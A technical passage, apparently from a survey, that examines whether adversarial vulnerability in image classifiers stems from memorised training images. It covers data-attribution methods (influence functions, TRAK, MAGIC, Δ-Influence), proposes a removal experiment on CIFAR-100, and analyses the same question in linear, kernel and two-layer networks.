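The factor H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which changing the model's parameters barely raises the loss on the other training images, so influence differs from resemblance. In a classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s, every training 7 resembles a test 7 in pixel values, but Koh and Liang found that many of them made the classifier less confident about the test digit. To check the formula, they took one misclassified MNIST digit, removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and retrained a simple linear classifier each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

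Influence functions are harder to apply to neural networks because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. The Hessian H is also too large to write out, with over 10^14 entries for a network with 11 million parameters. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedies. Researchers replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation of H with no negative eigenvalues and λ is a small number that makes the sum invertible. They then approximate the product of the inverse and the test image's gradient without writing out the full matrix. LiSSA does this by repeated multiplication on small batches of data, and EK-FAC by breaking each layer's part of the matrix into much smaller matrices. After that, each training image needs only one gradient and one dot product.

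Memorised images cause a further problem, which a model with one parameter can illustrate. Let a be how strongly a network applies the label "lobster" around a mislabelled crab, and suppose that training minimises

(a − 1)²/2 + 0.1 × a²/2

The first term is the loss on the crab, and the second represents everything that favours the correct answer. The minimum is at a = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Without the crab, a would be 0, so removing it lowers a by 0.91. The influence function divides the crab's gradient at the minimum (0.09) by the total curvature (1.1) and predicts a fall of only 0.08. This estimate is eleven times too small because the network has almost fitted the crab, so the crab's gradient is small. Dividing by the curvature without the crab (0.1) gives the right answer. For a typical image, the other images supply nearly all the curvature, so the error is small. Influence functions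 may therefore underestimate the effect of the images that cause adversarial vulnerability under the memorisation hypothesis.

Self-influence, a related quantity, measures how much an image stands out from the rest of the training set in the network's features, so it need not shrink as the network fits the label. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, ranked training images by self-influence and found 94.1% of deliberately corrupted labels in the top 20%. Ranking by self-influence is a good way to find suspect images, but it does not identify which of them affect a particular attack.

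### Adapting the formula to attacks

Koh and Liang's formula concerns the loss on a fixed test image. An attacker chooses the perturbation δ to suit the network, so the relevant quantity is the highest loss within the perturbation budget Δ:

A(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)

Removing a training image changes the parameters, which may also change the best perturbation δ*. The chain rule gives one term for each effect:

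dA/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂δ) · (dδ*/dθ)

The second term is zero by the envelope theorem, a standard result about maxima. If δ* lies inside the budget, the loss is at a peak there, so a small shift in δ* does not change the loss to first order. Usually δ* lies on the edge of the budget. The loss may still rise outwards from there, but the attacker cannot exceed the budget, and the loss is already at its peak along the edge, so a small shift along the edge has no first-order effect either.

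The estimated effect of removing z on the loss under attack is therefore

(1/n) ∇L(x + δ*, y; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

which is the ordinary formula applied to the adversarial example with its true label. A negative value marks an image whose removal should make the attack less effective.

The shift in δ* matters once many images are removed. After retraining, the attacker can always find a perturbation at least as effective as the old one, so keeping the old one makes removal look more effective than it is. The attacker's gain from readjusting grows roughly with the square of the change in parameters. Suppose removing one image lowers the loss at the old perturbation by 1 unit, and the attacker recovers 0.001 units by readjusting. Removing 100 images with similar effects would lower the loss by 100 units, and the attacker would recover 10. With 1,000 images, the attacker would recover the entire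 reduction if the approximation still held.

The formula can also fail for a single image if two different perturbations work equally well, because removing the image may stop one from working without affecting the other.

*Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar name for a different tool. Its function estimates how a model changes when robust training replaces standard training, not when someone removes a training image.

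### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Influence can also be measured statistically. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images, and the same design would work for attacks. One would generate new attacks against each network, record the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each test photograph, and compare these sizes between networks trained with a given image and networks trained without it.

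Noise limits which images this search can find. Let σ be the standard deviation of that smallest perturbation across networks. With 4,000 networks, chance alone makes the two averages differ by about 0.03σ for a typical training image, and by about 0.15σ for the most extreme of 50,000. Only an image with an effect larger than about 0.15σ would stand out.

Datamodels use the same kind of data more efficiently. Researchers train thousands of networks on random subsets of the training images, then fit a simple rule that predicts a network's output from which images it was trained on. In the linear form, each image has a weight, and the prediction is a constant plus the weights of all the images present. To look for a small set that controls one answer, researchers remove the images with the largest weights until the rule predicts a different answer, then retrain the network to check whether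 its answer changes. Retraining is essential because the rule was fitted only to random subsets.

TRAK needs far fewer networks. It treats a trained network as linear near its final parameters, compresses each image's gradient by random projection, and averages the scores over several networks.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through training. Each training step depends on the previous parameters and on the weights of the images in the current batch. The program trains the network, then works back from the last step to the first, calculating how a small change in each image's weight at that step would have altered the final measurement. Summing these effects over all steps gives the total effect of each image's weight.

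To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, retrained a small ResNet, and compared the actual loss on each test image with the loss MAGIC predicted. They repeated this for many random subsets. The average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%.

These results are impressive, but predicting the effect of removing the most harmful images is harder. The effects of helpful and harmful images mostly cancel out in a random subset, but they add up when every image is chosen for being harmful. If individual effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, removing 500 random images typically shifts the loss by about 22s from the average, while removing the 500 most harmful shifts it by about 1,330s. A straight-line prediction is less reliable for a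 shift sixty times larger. The test also used unaltered photographs rather than attacked ones.

MAGIC takes about 15 minutes per measurement on CIFAR-10 using a single high-end processor, or three to five times as long as training the network. The per-attack version of the hypothesis needs a separate calculation for every attack, so explaining 10,000 attacks would take about 2,500 hours. The single-set version would need only one calculation per network to rank all 50,000 training images, because the measurement can be any single number, including the average loss under attack over thousands of photographs.

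MAGIC also requires the result to change smoothly when the image weights change slightly, which is not true of many standard training methods. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and measuring the images' influence only from that point on. This misses their influence during the early steps, but for memorised images that influence may be small, since networks do most of their memorising later.

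### One network or the average network

Training twice on the same images can produce networks with different weak points. Asking which images made a particular network vulnerable is therefore different from asking which images make networks trained on that dataset vulnerable in general.

MAGIC predicts how one particular network would have turned out with different training data. It does this by fixing everything random about training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. Averaging its predictions over many random seeds shows how networks would turn out in general. The memorisation hypothesis is mainly about this average, because it is meant to explain why networks in general are fragile. Predictions for a single network matter more for attacks that fool only one network, such as those that Nakkiran constructed. A training image might cause such an attack with one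 seed and have nothing to do with it under another.

Randomness in training can completely hide the effect of a single image. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, removed single images from a training set of only 500 CIFAR-10 images. They compared ten training runs with each image to ten without it, using five saved versions of the model from each run. For every pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the training image had no effect. The average p-value was 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the order of the batches varied. If no image had any effect, the expected average would be about 0.5. They found a few pairs with a consistent influence and recommend trusting attribution only for those.

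With 50,000 training images, a typical image should matter even less. If removing an image changes a measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation across seeds, it takes about 800 networks trained with the image and 800 trained without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They treat training as drawing a network at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and ask how removing an image changes the whole distribution. In one small regression task, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method based only on averages ranked a different point as most influential.

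The same could happen with attacks. Suppose the smallest successful perturbation for a photograph averages 2/255 across networks, whether or not they were trained on a certain image. If it ranges from 0.5/255 to 3.5/255 in networks trained on the image but stays close to 2/255 in the others, the image makes some networks much more fragile, although its average influence is zero.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also better justify using influence functions on neural networks. They prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long enough training run gives the same result as the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum. It supports using the formula for measuring the effect of a slight change in an image's weight, but it does not remove the error in extrapolating to complete removal, which was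 elevenfold in the example of the mislabelled crab.

### Why groups are harder than single images

Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical images of crabs, both labelled "lobster". In the one-parameter model, the first term doubles and the minimum moves to a = 2/2.1, or about 0.95. Removing one image lowers a only to 0.91, because the other still supports the wrong label. Adding the effects of removing each image separately predicts a fall of 0.09, but removing both lowers a by 0.95, to 0. A search that scores images individually would therefore rank both as harmless.

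Adding up the effects of removing individual images can also overstate their combined effect. If an attack works only when two training images are both present, removing either one stops it. Each image's measured effect is then the full effect, so the sum is twice the true value.

Random subsets partly solve the masking problem. When Feldman and Zhang's 70% samples leave out one of the two crabs, the other is also missing about 30% of the time, so the comparison detects about 30% of their joint effect. If one of five near-duplicates is left out, the other four are all missing at once less than 1% of the time. Smaller samples would help, but they would produce less accurate networks, whose weaknesses may have different causes.

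Taking the k images with the highest individual scores finds the most influential set only if the images' effects are additive. Removing a few images, retraining and ranking again would catch images that score highly only after others are removed, a pattern Carlini and colleagues saw in their privacy experiments. It would still miss a group whose members all start with low scores. Grouping near-duplicates first and scoring each group as a unit would be a sensible precaution.

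Planted images are a real example of masking. In a BadNet attack, the trigger is a small patch in the corner of the picture. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in earlier work, removing a random half of the planted images did not stop the attack, but removing all of them did.

### Attacked images and their nearest neighbours

One way to test the memorisation hypothesis is to look for a training image that strongly influences the network's wrong answer and is close to the attacked photograph in the network's last layer. If the attack moved the photograph into the basin around a memorised training image, that image should have both properties.

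In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) compared influence with closeness in ResNet-34 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For each clean or attacked image, they used influence functions to find the training images that most supported the network's prediction, then measured how far these were from the image in the last layer. The most supportive training images were usually among the nearest neighbours of clean images, but were much further from attacked images.

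The difference was large enough to detect attacks. A simple classifier using these distances and ranks separated PGD examples from clean images with an AUC of 98.3% on CIFAR-10, 96.6% on CIFAR-100 and 96.2% on SVHN. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked image a more suspicious score than a random clean one. For another attack on CIFAR-10, the distance to the most supportive images alone gave an AUC of 99.8%, compared with 82.1% for the distance to the images that most opposed the answer.

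This is mild evidence against basins around individual memorised images, since influence and closeness did not coincide where the hypothesis predicts that they should. The result fits better with attacks that combine weak support from many images. But Cohen and colleagues could easily have missed a single responsible image. To save time, they computed the influence on each test image of a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images, so a particular memorised image was absent about four times in five. The influence function may also have underestimated the effect of any such image that was present. They aimed to detect attacks, and did not retrain without the influential images.

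### Testing the tools on planted images

Nobody knows which natural training images cause an attack, or whether any do, so attribution methods need a test with a known answer, such as finding planted images. The Δ-Influence study, co-authored by Sanyal, planted 500 altered images in CIFAR-10 and tried to find them starting from a single misclassified test image.

The study used three attacks. BadNet uses a visible patch, and the frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew slightly alters training images without changing their labels, so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image.

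Δ-Influence first uses EK-FAC to score each training image's influence on the misclassified image. It then blurs, recolours or rotates the misclassified image, gives it a random label, and computes the scores again. This breaks the link with the planted images, whose influence should fall sharply. The method flags training images whose influence falls under nearly all of these changes. The table shows the share of the 500 planted images that each method found, followed by the share of flagged images that were planted.

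| Attack on CIFAR-10 | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.6%, 1.9% | 67.1%, 2.8% | 99.1%, 17.6% |
| Frequency trigger | 70.6%, 1.4% | 100%, 2.9% | 100%, 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 49.8%, 1.0% | 17.4%, 0.8% | 19.4%, 3.3% |

The planted images make up 1% of the training set, so flagging images at random would be right 1% of the time. Against that baseline, TRAK and EK-FAC were poor at identifying the planted images, and on Witches' Brew they did no better than chance. Images that contribute to an attack without having been planted are probably harder to find, because they share no common trigger. If a search with these methods found no small set of responsible images, that would be weak evidence that none exists.

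For Witches' Brew, retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged, which included 19.4% of the 500 planted images, stopped the attack completely. Retraining without the other 80.6% of the planted images left it fully effective. This suggests that about 97 planted images caused nearly all of the attack's effect, much as the per-attack version of the memorisation hypothesis predicts.

However, the comparison was uneven. The method's precision was 3.3%, so it flagged about 2,800 clean images along with those 97 planted ones. The second retraining removed about 400 planted images and no clean ones. The missing control is to remove only the flagged clean images. If that also stopped the attack, the 97 planted images would not be solely responsible.

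Using several misclassified images helps when they have a common cause. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet in which a tenth of the training images carried a BadNet patch, the precision of Δ-Influence rose from 49.0% with one misclassified image to 66.7% with five. For natural adversarial examples, one could similarly compare each training image's influence on a photograph before and after the attack, then look for training images whose influence changes across many attacks. If a small set of training images is behind most attacks, those images should appear repeatedly.

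### A decisive experiment

The closest published experiment with standard training is in *Less is More* (Liu, Chen and Chen, 2018). The researchers removed training images on which a network had low confidence, retrained, and attacked the new network. On both MNIST and SVHN, attackers needed larger changes to fool the new networks, and the size of these changes increased with the number of images removed.

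This supports the contributory version of the hypothesis, but the removed sets were large. At the strictest setting, Liu and colleagues removed about 35,000 of MNIST's 60,000 images. On SVHN, removing 12,000 of 40,556 images also lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.3% to 89.4%. They compared the new networks with ones trained on all the images, but not with ones trained on random subsets of the same size. A training set of neat, typical digits has wider gaps between its classes, which could increase robustness even if memorisation played no part.

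A decisive experiment would choose images by their effect on attacks and include the missing comparisons. CIFAR-100 is a good dataset for it because memorisation scores are already available and its training set probably contains a few thousand wrong labels. The steps would be:

1. Train about 20 networks with different seeds on all 50,000 images, using standard training, until they fit nearly every label.
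2. Attack half of the test photographs. Estimate how removing each training image would change the result, and average the estimates over photographs and networks.
3. Remove the k images whose removal should help most, with k set to 50, 500 and 2,500. Retrain with 20 new seeds each time.
4. Attack the new networks from scratch on the other half of the test photographs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after removing k random images, k mislabelled images and the k images with the highest memorisation scores.

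Researchers should choose training images using one set of photographs and measure the effect of removing them on another, so that noise in the first set does not inflate the result. It would also be useful to add a fourth comparison that removes the images that most reduce ordinary accuracy, because a gain in robustness might only reflect a better classifier. To limit masking, researchers should treat near-duplicates as one unit and rank the images again after each round of removal.

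Attacking the retrained networks from scratch is essential because the old adversarial examples were made for the old networks. In Nakkiran's experiments, only about half of ordinary PGD examples transferred to a new network trained on the same data. Nearly half of the old attacks would therefore seem to fail after retraining even if nobody had removed any images, yet the new networks could be just as easy to fool with different perturbations.

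The experiment should measure the smallest perturbation that fools the network, not robust accuracy at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues' results imply that this perturbation is between 1/255 and 3/255 for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Even if removing 50 training images doubled it, which would be remarkable, robust accuracy at 8/255 would still be close to zero.

The ranking in step 2 can target the same quantity. Let m be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. At the nearest point where the network's answer changes, m is zero. If removing an image would raise m at that point by Δm, the boundary moves away from the photograph by about

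Δm / ‖∇ₓm‖

where ‖∇ₓm‖ is how steeply m changes with the pixels. This holds when the budget limits the total length of the change. An influence function or MAGIC can estimate Δm.

If a network misclassifies a photograph without any attack, the researchers can count that photograph's distance as zero. If they instead left out each network's misclassified photographs, they would be comparing the networks on different sets of photographs. They could also report results for the photographs that every network classifies correctly. They should use several strong attacks.

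The per-attack version needs a separate test. For each of, say, 100 photographs, the researchers would rank the training images for that photograph alone, remove the top 1, 5 or 50, retrain the network, and attack the same photograph again. They would also retrain networks on all the images to measure how much the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each photograph varies by chance.

These experiments don't require exceptional computing resources. Based on Ilyas and Engstrom's figures, their small network should take three to five minutes to train on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 should take about as long because it has the same number and size of images. Testing three set sizes, five ways of choosing images and 20 seeds would mean training 300 networks, which would take 15 to 25 hours on one processor. Training the networks until they fit every label would take longer, running the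 attacks would add more time, and the per-attack test would require several thousand more training runs.

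## Whether an attack is built from a few training images or from many

For some classifiers, the direction of every attack is exactly a sum of contributions from all the training images. The dispute over whether attacks reflect a few images or a shared pattern then comes down to how evenly those contributions are spread and what the images have in common.

### The sum behind an attack

Take a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, which computes w · x and answers with the sign. Gradient descent starts from w = 0, and each step adds a small multiple of

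Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

With the usual logistic loss, aᵢ is one minus the probability that the classifier currently gives to the label of image i. Nothing else ever enters w, so after training

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

where the weight αᵢ is the total that image i has added over all the steps. An attacker with a limit on the total length of the change moves an image of class y in the direction −yw. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker uses only the signs of w's components, which come from the same sum.

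The weights give some support to the memorisation hypothesis. An image stops adding to w once the classifier gets it right with high confidence. This takes longer for mislabelled or atypical images, so memorised images tend to have larger weights.

Kernel methods give a similar sum. The classifier computes Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where the kernel K(xᵢ, x) measures how alike two images are. The attack direction at x is then a sum of the slopes of K, one for each training image. Only the nearest training images contribute much if K falls off quickly with distance, while nearly all of them do if it falls off slowly.

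### Ten heavy images among a thousand

Large weights on a few training images do not establish whether an attack is built from those few or from many, as an invented example shows. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 training images, ten with a weight of 10 and 990 with a weight of 1. Each image has an individual part of length 1, perpendicular to the individual parts of all the others.

If the images are orthogonal, the squared length of the attack direction is the sum of the squared lengths of their weighted contributions. The ten heavily weighted images contribute 10 × 10² = 1,000, and the other 990 images contribute 990 in total. So one per cent of the images account for about half the squared length.

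Now suppose each image also contains a faint class pattern one tenth as long as its individual part, added in one class and subtracted in the other. The individual parts point in different directions, so their combined squared length is still 1,990. The class patterns all point the same way once multiplied by their labels, so their lengths add directly to 0.1 × (100 + 990) = 109. This shared part has a squared length of 11,881, about 86% of the total squared length. The ten heavy images contribute only 9% of the shared part's length.

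The general formula for correctly labelled images is

share of the common pattern = s²n / (1 + s²n), with n = (Σ αᵢ)² / Σ αᵢ²

Here s is the length of the shared part relative to the individual part, and n is the effective number of images, which equals the actual number when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single image dominates. In the example, n is 597. With 50,000 equally weighted images, a shared part a hundredth as long as the individual parts would still account for 83% of the squared length.

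The same example also gives the distance from a new image to the decision boundary. Suppose the new image contains the class pattern and an individual part unlike any in the training set. Its distance is its score divided by the length of w:

| The ten heavy images | Share of the common pattern | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 10, correct labels | 86% | 0.093 |
| Weight 10, wrong labels | 80% | 0.089 |
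| Weight 50, correct labels | 46% | 0.068 |
| Weight 50, wrong labels | 8% | 0.029 |

If the other weights stayed the same, removing the ten images would bring the distance to 0.095 in every row. At a weight of 10, removing them hardly increases the distance, even when the labels are wrong. At a weight of 50 with wrong labels, it more than triples the distance, which is the kind of effect the single-set version of the hypothesis predicts. So the hypothesis requires very uneven weights, preferably on wrongly labelled images.

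However, no amount of cleaning could raise the distance above 0.1, which is the distance for a classifier that uses only the class pattern. This is a tenth of the image's length because the pattern is faint.

### Two-layer networks and one perturbation for every image

Some small neural networks, though not linear, also end up with weights that are weighted sums of training images. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic or a similar loss, and idealises training as infinitely many infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that such training, once it classifies every training image correctly, moves towards a solution of the margin problem of making the parameters as small as possible while keeping yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image. Strictly, the theorems guarantee only that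 the network meets the first-order conditions for a solution, but these are enough to make each neuron's weight vector such a sum. Only images with yᵢf(xᵢ) exactly equal to 1, those "on the margin", can have a weight above zero in it.

From this, Vardi and colleagues derived a perturbation that works on the whole training set. Let there be m training images of length √d, nearly perpendicular to one another, with a share of at least c in each class. Then some multiple of

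z = Σ yᵢxᵢ

flips the network's answer on every training image when subtracted from those in class +1 and added to those in class −1. Every image enters the sum with the same weight. The length needed is at most of the order of √(d/(c²m)), so the guarantee gets stronger as more images contribute. Yet a network exists that fits the same data and withstands any change up to a constant fraction of √d.

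Their simplest example has d training images, each lying along its own axis, half in each class. A robust network gives each image its own neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron silent for all other images. To change an answer, an attacker has to move an image by at least √d/2, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-sized input. Another network leaves out the thresholds and has smaller parameters, which makes it a better solution to the margin problem. But each image now lies exactly on the boundary where all the other neurons switch on. An attacker can reverse the answer by adding a little of each image from the opposite class, for a total change of 2√2, or about 2.8.

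With 3,072 dimensions, this attack draws on 1,536 images. After ten of them are deleted along with their neurons, the same perturbation still moves the output from +1 to −0.99. Stopping it would require deleting half of the images, and the attacker could then make the perturbation larger.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels, in d = 100 to 1,000 dimensions. A single perturbation, far shorter than √d, flipped the classification of every point on the margin. Points within 10% of the margin were counted as on it, and they made up at least 92% of the training set, even when the set was much larger than the theorem allows. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made no significant difference.

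Because the labels were random, the networks could fit these points only by memorising them. The experiment therefore supports a link between memorisation and fragility, but no small group of points was responsible for the fragility. It is not a fair test of whether a small group could be responsible, because all the points were equally atypical and there was no reason for a few to matter more than the rest.

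### From training images to new ones

The theorem covers only attacks on training images, and it allows few training images. For CIFAR-sized inputs, which have 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 1,024 images if they are exactly perpendicular and fewer than 20 if they point in random directions. At most 3,072 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in that many dimensions, and real photographs are much more alike than random directions.

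Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed part of this restriction. Their data fall into k equally common clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres μⱼ have a length of √d and are nearly perpendicular, but the images within a cluster can be as similar as one likes. Given enough training images to cover every cluster, the trained network classifies nearly all new images correctly. Still, a multiple of

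z = Σ yⱼμⱼ

flips its answer on nearly all of them. This perturbation is at most of the order of √(d/k) long if both classes have a fair share of the clusters, whereas a robust network exists that withstands changes of √d/8. The proof shows that the training images of each cluster, taken together, have a total weight of the same order as those of any other.

In this setting, the perturbation depends on the cluster centres, so it would be the same for a network trained on entirely different images from the same clusters. This explains why attacks can transfer between networks that share no training images.

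Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores every training image and so memorises as much as any method can. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule is about as robust as possible, while the network is fragile. The network is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule responds to one cluster at a time. *Feature Averaging*, a 2024 paper, examines this bias of gradient descent.

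But the theorem leaves out the cases that matter most to the memorisation hypothesis. Its clusters are equally common, so there is no long tail of atypical images of the kind Feldman describes. It also excludes label noise. Frei and colleagues limit the size of the training set because an extremely large one would contain images with opposite labels near the same cluster centre, and they say that networks which fit such noise are much harder to analyse. The theorem's geometric conditions also allow at most nine clusters at CIFAR's 3,072 dimensions, when the centres are exactly perpendicular vectors of length about 55 and the clusters have a radius of about 1.

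*Feature Purification* (2020) describes another theoretical setting in which robust accuracy stays near zero even with infinitely many training images. In that limit, no finite group of images could have a noticeable share of the weight.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The same kind of sum may explain why, in an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples learned to classify ordinary images. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, start from a known result about two-layer networks trained on nearly perpendicular images. The neurons use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope γ instead of setting them to zero. After long enough training, the network classifies exactly like a linear classifier with w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. If all images have the same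 length, no weight λᵢ can be more than 3/γ² times another.

This limits how far a few images can dominate. With γ = 0.5, the largest weight is at most 12 times the smallest, close to the factor of 10 in the example above. With γ = 0.01, the limit is 30,000 times, which is too loose to rule out much.

Every perturbation is a multiple of w. A second network that trains on perturbed images with target labels tᵢ therefore receives two kinds of information. Kumano and colleagues show that it classifies a new image z by the sign of

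Σ λ′ᵢtᵢ(xᵢ · z) / Σ λ′ᵢ + ε (w · z) / ‖w‖

where the λ′ᵢ are the second network's own weights and ε is the length of each perturbation. The sum over xᵢ comes from the visible content of the images, and the term with w comes from the perturbations. If the targets are random, the visible contributions largely cancel, while the perturbations all push the same way. For a new image that is slightly similar to all N training images, the visible content contributes at most about d/N, and the perturbations contribute about d/√N. The second network then gives the same answers as the first.

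The exceptions are new images that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. For these, the two contributions can be similar in size, and the visible content may contribute more. A test photograph that depends on a single memorised training image may well be one of these exceptions.

Kumano and colleagues also ran the experiment on ordinary datasets, with larger networks. In one version they put the perturbations on random noise, so the second network never saw a natural picture. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for perturbations of limited total length. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and guessing would score 10%.

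| Perturbations added to | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, random targets | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Training images, next-class targets | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Random noise | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

Perturbations of a few pixels also worked on CIFAR-10 with random targets, giving 54.9%. The noise version failed on CIFAR-10, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to the difference between noise and natural images.

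The theory does not show that the information in a perturbation is a shared pattern. In the accompanying tests on artificial data, the first network learned random points in 10,000 dimensions with random labels, so there was no pattern to find. A second network, trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images, gave the right label for 99% of those points. It could only have learned these labels from what the first network had memorised, as in Wallace's smaller test with 32 points. A perturbation can therefore carry memorised labels as well as class patterns, but it carries them for the whole training set at once. Success on new photographs is still better evidence of a shared pattern.

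The assumptions are again far from practice. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires nearly perpendicular images and perturbations that shrink as the training set grows. In a later paper, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, they dropped both conditions and assumed instead that the network is very wide, so that its parameters hardly move during training. The attack direction at image x is then parallel to

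(1/N) Σ yᵢ Φ(x, xᵢ) Tᵢ xᵢ + a remainder

For a ReLU network, Φ(x, xᵢ) is the probability that a random neuron responds to both images. If all images have length √d, this probability is between ¼ and ½ for any pair. A training image that closely resembles the attacked photograph therefore gets at most twice the weight of a completely different one, other things being equal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks exploit a narrow region around one memorised image, at least in networks of this kind.

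Tᵢ, however, can differ greatly between images. It is the slope of the loss for image i, added up over training. For the logistic loss, this slope is one minus the network's confidence in the image's label. An image that the network gets wrong adds at least 0.5 per unit of training time, and one that it classifies with 99% confidence adds 0.01. If this gap lasted for most of the training, the weights would differ by a factor of 50 or more, enough for ten mislabelled images to matter a good deal in the invented example. The theorem holds whether or not the weights are even, so it doesn't show which account is right.

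### Attacks computed without a trained network

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, computed attacks directly from the training data. The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how similarly two images would change a network's parameters. For an infinitely wide network, it stays constant during training, and with a squared-error loss the output after time t has a closed form:

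f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−λtΘ(X, X))) Y

X stands for all the training images, Y for their labels and λ for the learning rate. The attacker computes the slope of f at x and changes each pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. The attacker needs the training images, their labels and the network's design, but no trained parameters, and so can find the network's weak points before training starts. Such attacks also fooled actual two-layer networks on tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, provided the networks were wide and trained with a small learning rate.

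The inverse matrix in the formula shows when a memorised image can get a very large weight. With a linear kernel, two images of length 1 with a similarity of 0.99 each get a weight of about 0.5 if they have the same label, and the slope of the fitted function is about 1. If one of them is mislabelled, the weights become 100 and the slope about 14, because the output must change from +1 to −1 over a very short distance. The theorems about nearly perpendicular images exclude such pairs.

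The last factor in the formula describes how quickly training fits each pattern. By the time the pair with matching labels is 99% fitted, the pair with conflicting labels is about 2% fitted, and its weights have reached 2.3 instead of 100. The mislabelled image would contribute little to an attack on the network at that stage. This is the simplest form of the late memorisation that Sanyal and colleagues observed in digits with flipped labels.

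Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel into its eigenvectors, which serve as features. Each eigenvector has one coefficient per training image. The most robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so training fits them first, and they were much the same across network designs. Useful features that an attacker could reverse came later. This order is consistent with both accounts, because faint shared patterns and individual exceptions can both have small eigenvalues. Telling the accounts apart would require checking whether the coefficients of the fragile features are spread over thousands of images or concentrated on a few.

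### What is known about deep networks

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this for a deep network trained on photographs. The closest result is from Vardi and colleagues, who found that at least 92% of random points lay on the margin of a two-layer network. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes robustness as largely unexplored even for kernel models that are overfitted with standard training.

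Training programs already compute the network's confidence in each label at every step, so it would be easy to add up the shortfalls for each image. Measuring the similarity the network assigns to two images would be harder, because in practical networks it changes during training in response to all the other images. Tsilivis and Kempe found that it changes even faster in adversarial training, which shifts importance towards robust features.

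Some of the vulnerability may not come from training images at all. The remainder in the formula for wide networks comes partly from the random starting parameters. Bubeck and colleagues proved that these parameters are enough to make an untrained network vulnerable. Melamed and colleagues show that what remains of them after training can produce a single perturbation that works on many images, along directions in which the training data never vary. So a perturbation that works on many images is not proof of a shared class pattern. But another network starts from different random values, so there is no reason to expect a perturbation that comes from the starting parameters to transfer to it.

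A full list of weights would still not show which images are responsible, because removing an image changes the weights of the others. In the pair with matching labels, each image supplies half of the attack direction. If one is removed and the classifier is retrained, the other's weight doubles to 1 and the direction stays almost unchanged. In the pair with conflicting labels, removing the mislabelled image cuts the other's weight from 100 to 1 and the slope from 14 to 1. Both attacks come entirely from two training images, but removing one makes the classifier harder to attack only in the conflicting pair.
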